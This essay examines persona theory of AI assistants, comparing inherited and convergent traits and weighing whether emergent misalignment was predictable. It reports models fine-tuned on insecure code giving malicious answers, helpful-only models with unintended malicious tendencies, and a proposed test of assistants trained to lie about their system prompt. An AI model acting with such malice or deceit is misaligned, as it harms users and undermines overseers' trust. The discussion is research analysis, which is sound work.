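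A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain the same basic arrangement of bones because all three developed from the forelimb of a common ancestor. Biologists call this likeness homology. Dolphins descend from land mammals, but their bodies resemble those of sharks because both animals need to move quickly through water. Biologists call it convergence when similar traits evolve separately like this.

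Marks and colleagues use the forelimb to explain why post-training would reuse personas. Evolution adapted an existing limb for flying and swimming instead of growing new limbs. Similarly, they expect training to adapt characters the network can already play, because most of what developers ask of an assistant is what a knowledgeable and decent person might say. They are less sure about a system that interprets data from industrial sensors or directly operates machinery in hundreds of factories, since adapting a human character might not be an easy way to learn those jobs.

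Strictly speaking, they compare the Assistant with the other characters inside a network, not with humans. But if inheritance can be cultural, as Lewontin allows, we can extend the comparison to humans. A child learns to apologize from other people, and a model learns it from what such people wrote, so their apologies have a common source.

Things that share an origin don't always stay alike. Human hands and flippers evolved from the same ancestral limb, but a flipper can't make the finger movements needed to play the piano. Similarly, one participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that heavy reinforcement learning might change the Assistant until it no longer resembles any character in the pre-training text, even though it developed from one.

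The critic's argument from selection seems more like a claim about convergence. An assistant has to explain things, cooperate and keep people's goodwill, as humans do, so it might come to behave like them even if it started out very different. The critic's bet about a model trained by aliens relies on similar reasoning, but there the shared pressure comes from the conditions of being a language model.

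Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro use convergence to explain a language model's grammar. Dutch speakers can shorten "dat is" to "das" in "dat is goed" ("that is good"), but not at the end of "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is"). A model that ignored this restriction would predict Dutch text slightly worse, so training pushes it towards the rule. But their definition of convergence requires a trait to evolve independently, and the model learned from people who already followed the rule, which looks much more like inheritance.

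One proposed test is whether a trained model can learn an unfamiliar human language from little data but struggles with an invented language that breaks universal grammar. The result would be evidence about the model's grammar, but not about whether that grammar arose independently, because a model trained on many human languages could have inherited a preference for grammars like theirs.

Useless details are often better evidence of inheritance than useful ones. A whale has no separate fingers, but its flipper contains finger bones, which we wouldn't expect from the demands of swimming alone. Claudius's blazer is similar, because running a shop by text message doesn't require a blazer.

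### Where an apology comes from

Apologising is harder to classify because it is useful. When Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and then corrected itself, it apologised for the confusion. It may have done so because people often apologise when they correct themselves in writing, or because training favoured apologies, which make users more forgiving. Both explanations predict an apology from a model that has learned from human text, but they would make different predictions for a model that had not.

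| Training | If apologies are inherited | If apologies are convergent |
|---|---|---|
| Human text without any apologies, then rewards for usefulness | Few apologies, perhaps pieced together from descriptions of regret | Apologies become common once they earn rewards |
| Text by aliens who never apologise, then rewards from human users | No apologies | Some way of soothing an annoyed user appears |
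| No text, with rewards for two networks that cooperate | No apologies | A signal that acknowledges a mistake and restores cooperation |

The first experiment would be the easiest to attempt, though removing every apology from a large collection of web text would be difficult. In the third, the networks might well develop a signal meaning "ignore my last message", since it would keep them from acting on mistakes. But that signal would only correct an error, as computers already do when they request damaged data again, and the networks would need some further reason to express regret.

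An assistant's apology could come from both inheritance and convergence. Biologists regard the wings of bats and birds as homologous as forelimbs, which both groups inherited from a common ancestor, but convergent as wings, because that ancestor couldn't fly and each group evolved flight separately. Similarly, a model could learn to apologise from human text and then do it more often because later training rewarded it.

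## Whether the likeness was, or could have been, predicted

Most explanations of the likeness come from people who already knew about it, and almost any outcome can look natural once somebody has explained it. If the likeness was predictable, somebody should have predicted it, so it helps to know what people wrote before they had used an assistant like Claude.

### Forecasts from before the chatbots

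Alan Turing came fairly close to predicting the likeness. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the imitation game, he suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He thought that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. In a sample conversation, the player declines to write a sonnet, then takes half a minute to add two numbers and gets the answer wrong.

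Turing foresaw humanlike conversation and even humanlike slips, but he treated the slips as tactics, since a machine that always did perfect arithmetic would be recognized as a machine. Claudius's promise to turn up in a blazer was also a humanlike slip, but Claudius wasn't trying to fool anyone in a game.

Later writers on the dangers of AI often warned readers not to expect a human-like machine. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, wrote that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it could use your atoms for something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that an AI's motives could be less human than an alien's. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food and injury, but an AI needn't care about either.

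Bostrom allowed for an exception, which was that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. He was thinking of brain scans, but human text has turned out to be a looser template. Both writers were mainly concerned with systems far more powerful than today's assistants, so a chatbot that sounds frustrated doesn't refute them. But their warnings would have been a poor guide to how the first widely used assistants would sound.

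Researchers who studied language models disagreed about what to expect from them. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as stitching together sequences of words without reference to meaning. They foresaw that models would repeat the prejudices in their training text and that people would read too much into fluent output. Andreas argued in 2022 that models infer the beliefs and goals of whoever is writing. That September, nearly three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the pseudonymous writer janus introduced the idea of a model as a simulator in the essay *Simulators*. Shanahan and colleagues later adopted the idea.

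Andreas and janus came closest to foreseeing what Marks and colleagues describe, and the persona essay credits them both. But they wrote after GPT-3 had shown that a model could write in many voices, so they were partly describing what they had seen. Predicting that a model can simulate a frustrated person is also different from predicting that a product trained to be helpful will sound frustrated. A reader of *Simulators* could reasonably have expected post-training to produce an assistant that always stayed calm.

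### Knowing how it turned out

The LessWrong critic was judging in retrospect, which can distort people's judgements through what psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people a short account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Fischhoff told some readers nothing about the ending and told each of the other groups that a different outcome had occurred. People tended to rate the outcome they were told about as more likely than the uninformed readers did, even when asked to answer as though they didn't know the ending.

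Anyone who now judges that a useful, text-trained chatbot was 80% likely to behave like a human already knows the outcome, as Fischhoff's informed readers did. The estimate may be right, but they can't easily check what they would have said in 2015.

Philosophers have a related puzzle, the problem of old evidence, which Glymour (1980) raised in *Theory and Evidence*. Mercury's orbit shifts by slightly more each century than Newton's theory of gravity can explain. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein's theory accounted for the difference in 1915, and physicists took it as strong support for Einstein. But Bayes's rule, for a theory T and evidence E, is

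P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E).

If everyone is already certain of the evidence E, then P(E) and P(E | T) are both 1 for a theory T, so P(T | E) equals P(T). Explaining a known fact apparently adds no support for the theory, which seems wrong.

A common reply is to ask how probable the evidence would have been for someone who didn't already know it. Einstein's theory does very well by this standard, because it gave almost exactly the right figure for Mercury and had no adjustable number that he could have tuned to fit. Known facts can therefore support a theory. But the test requires people to set aside what they know, and Fischhoff's readers did that badly. The test works best when the theory leaves little room for adjustment, and persona theory leaves quite a lot.

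### A result that few people expected

People's expectations are better documented for emergent misalignment than for the likeness in general, because people were asked about it before they knew the result. Owain Evans, who directs the nonprofit Truthful AI and worked with Betley on the original experiments, told the podcast host Filan (2025) that the team found the effect by accident.

The researchers had been studying whether models can describe their own habits. They trained a model to write insecure code and tested whether it would report doing so, which it did. It also rated itself low on alignment, which is roughly how well its aims suit people. Betley wondered whether that rating was accurate and began asking the model about things unrelated to code. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis. Evans was sceptical at first, since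 training on such a narrow task might have broken the model so that it gave random answers.

In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said he wasn't aware of any theory or conceptual argument that had predicted the effect. The team also ran a "little survey" in which people tried to predict the result without knowing that the team already had it. The respondents didn't expect it. A small survey can't show how surprised researchers in general would have been, but it avoids hindsight bias, unlike most other claims in this dispute.

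The survey is less informative about persona theory. Theories often have consequences that their supporters haven't worked out, and Filan said he wouldn't have thought to test for this one. A supporter might have predicted the effect if asked the right question, or might have answered that careless programmers are usually nice.

Some people claim to have expected it. One LessWrong commenter wrote that emergent misalignment was exactly the sort of thing they would have predicted five years earlier, because they expected training to generalise in all kinds of crazy ways. Another replied that the details were new, because the retrained models behaved like cartoon villains, whereas people had worried about complex and inscrutable aims. I think the reply is right about what counts as a forecast, because someone who expects one of a thousand equally likely strange results still gets about 10 bits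 of surprisal from whichever one occurs.

A later case is awkward for persona theorists. AI companies train some models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure what the models could do without safeguards. Evans told 80,000 Hours that some of Anthropic's models of this kind had malicious tendencies of their own, which the company had neither intended nor noticed. Persona theory makes this look easy to predict, since a person willing to help anyone build a bomb probably has other bad traits. Yet Anthropic, which published the persona essay, seems not to have predicted it, though perhaps different people there trained the models.

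### Whether the opposite result would have fitted

Under the persona essay on LessWrong, a commenter objected that Marks and colleagues could have explained the opposite results equally well. If training on insecure code had not made models malicious, persona theorists could have said that secure code is hard to write, that most people who get it wrong are well-meaning but poorly taught, and that the model had correctly inferred that kind of character.

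Marks replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary accidents, because the Assistant puts a vulnerability into somebody's program for no apparent reason. He thought that failing to find emergent misalignment wouldn't have been strong evidence against the theory, but that it would be "insane" to count that result in the theory's favour.

The commenter disagreed about the examples, with some justification. Marks estimated that about a sixth of them insert a command that lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file. Many programmers do this to get rid of an error message. Another example, which Marks picked at random, fills in a line of a health app with a function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data, as a hurried beginner might well do.

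The 6,000 examples look more deliberate as a set. The Assistant usually adds only a few lines, and according to Marks those lines always contain a vulnerability, whereas even bad programmers get some things right.

The two also disagreed about base rates, or how common malicious programmers are to begin with. Suppose that 10 programmers in 10,000 are malicious and always leave a security hole, while 10% of the other 9,990 leave one by accident. An insecure program then comes from one of 10 malicious programmers or 999 careless ones, so the chance of malice is about 1%. The commenter is right that the programmer is almost certainly not malicious. But seeing the program raised the chance of malice tenfold, from 0.1%, and Marks is right that persona theory predicts a rise.

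Marks argued that only this rise over the original model needs explaining, because the comparison cancels out how common malice was at the start. (His reply also has the commenter agreeing that insecure code is more likely than not to be malicious. The commenter had said nearly the opposite, but Marks's argument doesn't need it.)

The measured rates are consistent with a modest rise. Evans told Filan that the original GPT-4o gave essentially no misaligned answers in thousands of samples. After training on insecure code, it gave them 6% of the time on questions the team had chosen in advance, and 20% on questions picked because the effect was strong on them. A model trained on secure code gave them perhaps 1 or 2% of the time, possibly because any narrow training makes answers to unrelated questions a little more random. The insecurity of the code therefore seems to account for about four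 or five of the six percentage points.

The retrained GPT-4o was harmless about 94% of the time on the questions chosen in advance, which also undermines part of the commenter's argument. The commenter said that a model that stayed harmless 99% of the time would support persona theory, but that emergent misalignment counted against the theory because it implied that nearly all insecure code is malicious. The 94% figure is much closer to the first case than to the second.

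The size of the rise is a harder problem for Marks. As with the pleasant saboteur, even thousands of examples aren't enough to tell malicious programmers from harmless ones who always leave holes. If 0.1% of programmers are malicious, as before, the chance of malice after all those examples depends on how common these harmless programmers are.

| Programmers who always leave holes through ignorance (invented) | Chance of malice after thousands of examples |
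|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 1.5% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

The middle row matches the 6% that the researchers found only because I chose 1.5% to make it match. Without a measurement of how many such programmers the training text contains, persona theory could be consistent with any of these rows. The measured rate is also hard to interpret because, as Evans points out, a consistently evil character could answer a question about dinner guests without revealing that it is evil.

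Better measurements would help both sides. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a test that measures how much each of eight kinds of behaviour has changed from the original model and compares that with the change after matched harmless training. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ a great deal in which behaviours changed. A persona theorist could predict which behaviours will change, then use such a test to check. For example, a malicious character should lie and give dangerous advice, while a careless one should make more mistakes without wishing anyone harm.

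Some evidence suggests that apparent malice matters. Evans told Filan that training on subtly harmful medical advice, such as telling people not to see a doctor when they urgently need one, produced more misaligned answers than training on insecure code. He also suggested to 80,000 Hours that insecure code affects weaker models less because they may not recognize that the Assistant is exposing an unsuspecting user to attack. Both findings fit Marks's view that models respond to what the examples imply about a character, but he could have predicted them only if he had made that argument beforehand.

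Marks denied looking for facts to fit his theory. He said that emergent misalignment helped convince him and also swayed other people who had been sceptical. The commenter answered that this doesn't rule out hindsight bias, because Marks might have found the opposite result just as convincing when he heard it. Only a prediction written down beforehand would rule that out.

That standard is strict but fair, and Marks's position is at least coherent. Suppose someone gives persona theory a 50% chance of being true, and thinks emergent misalignment has a 30% chance of occurring if the theory is true and 3% if it is false. Finding the effect raises the theory's probability to 91%, while not finding it would have lowered it only to 42%. A null result can therefore be weak evidence against a theory even when a positive result is strong evidence for it. Nobody can now establish whether Marks would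 have given 30% and 3% before the result was known.

The commenter conceded that persona theory would have more trouble explaining both possible results of the experiment with archaic bird names. If the model had gone on answering as a modern person, a persona theorist would have had to suppose that a sizeable group of people today use outdated bird names for fun. The internet is so much larger than the surviving text of the nineteenth century that it might contain enough of these obscure hobbyists, but the commenter admitted that this was a stretch. I agree, so the bird experiment is better evidence for personas than the more famous one.

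### Predictions that could still fail

The persona essay does contain predictions that don't depend on known results. Marks and colleagues consider an assistant that must keep secret its system prompt, the standing instructions from the company using it. Developers could train it to claim that it doesn't know what the instructions are, or to answer that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the secret, but only the first is a lie, so the theory predicts that training on the first will make the assistant more likely to lie about other things. Somebody could test this by training one copy of a model on each reply and comparing the copies' honesty on unrelated questions. If they were equally honest, the prediction would fairly clearly have failed.

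Another reader of the essay proposed an experiment that could test a numerical prediction. Researchers would train a model on documents about two imaginary assistants. John likes the beach, football and Renaissance art, while Sam likes the beach, basketball and Dutch painting. The researchers would then train the model to say it likes the beach, and ask it about sport. If three quarters of the documents describe John, and the model weights each character by how often he appears in them, it should choose football about three times as often as basketball. Real models may not follow the proportions so closely, but researchers could write down the prediction before starting.

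The essay's prediction about dangerous behaviour is much looser. Marks and colleagues expect such behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment rather than from alien drives. Since almost any attempt to gain power can be described as ambition, they would need to specify what an alien drive would look like.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) takes the more practical approach of trying to predict misalignment from training data. One of its prompts has an AI judge rate sample rows from 0 to 100 on several features, including whether they teach a coherent bad character and whether the bad behaviour looks intentional or merely incompetent. The second of these ratings addresses the point on which Marks and the commenter disagreed. But the prompt presents these features as ones that research has already shown to matter, so accurate forecasts would mostly confirm that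 old findings carry over to new data. To learn whether the idea of a character improves the forecasts, someone would have to compare those made with and without the character rating.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that persona theory explains a good deal about present assistants, but predicts that an assistant will lose its likeness to humans as it becomes a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. It argues that the training text describes no real superintelligence for the model to imitate, and that reinforcement learning would extend Claude's character differently from the way people grow up. A reader who also reasoned from personas objected that there would be no sudden break, because the motives and quirks that training had strengthened would mostly persist.
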